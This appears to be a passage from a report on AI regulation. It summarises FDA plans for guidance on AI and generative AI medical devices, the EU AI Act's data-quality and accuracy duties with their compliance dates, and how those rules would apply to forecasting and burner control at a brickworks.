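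Other parts of the US framework are unfinished. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency aims to finalise in fiscal year 2027 its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and to draft guidance on generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the factors in the paper's framework include how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

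The EU's AI Act covers many more fields but reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the setting in which the provider intends the system to work, which is close to Dietterich's demand that data cover the operating conditions. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, maintained consistently throughout the system's life. Providers must state that level in the instructions for use, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to make the system robust. The Act sets no single accuracy figure for all systems, so a buyer still has to decide what is good enough.

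These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain biometric systems
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices

A system already on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Once the duties apply, providers must also monitor their systems in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

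The amended Act, like the cost calculation, treats forecasting and control at the brickworks differently. The output forecast should fall outside the high-risk rules, because a system that only optimises performance does not count as a safety component. Automatic burner control might count as one, since the term covers any system whose failure would endanger health or safety. If the kiln is legally machinery, most of the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
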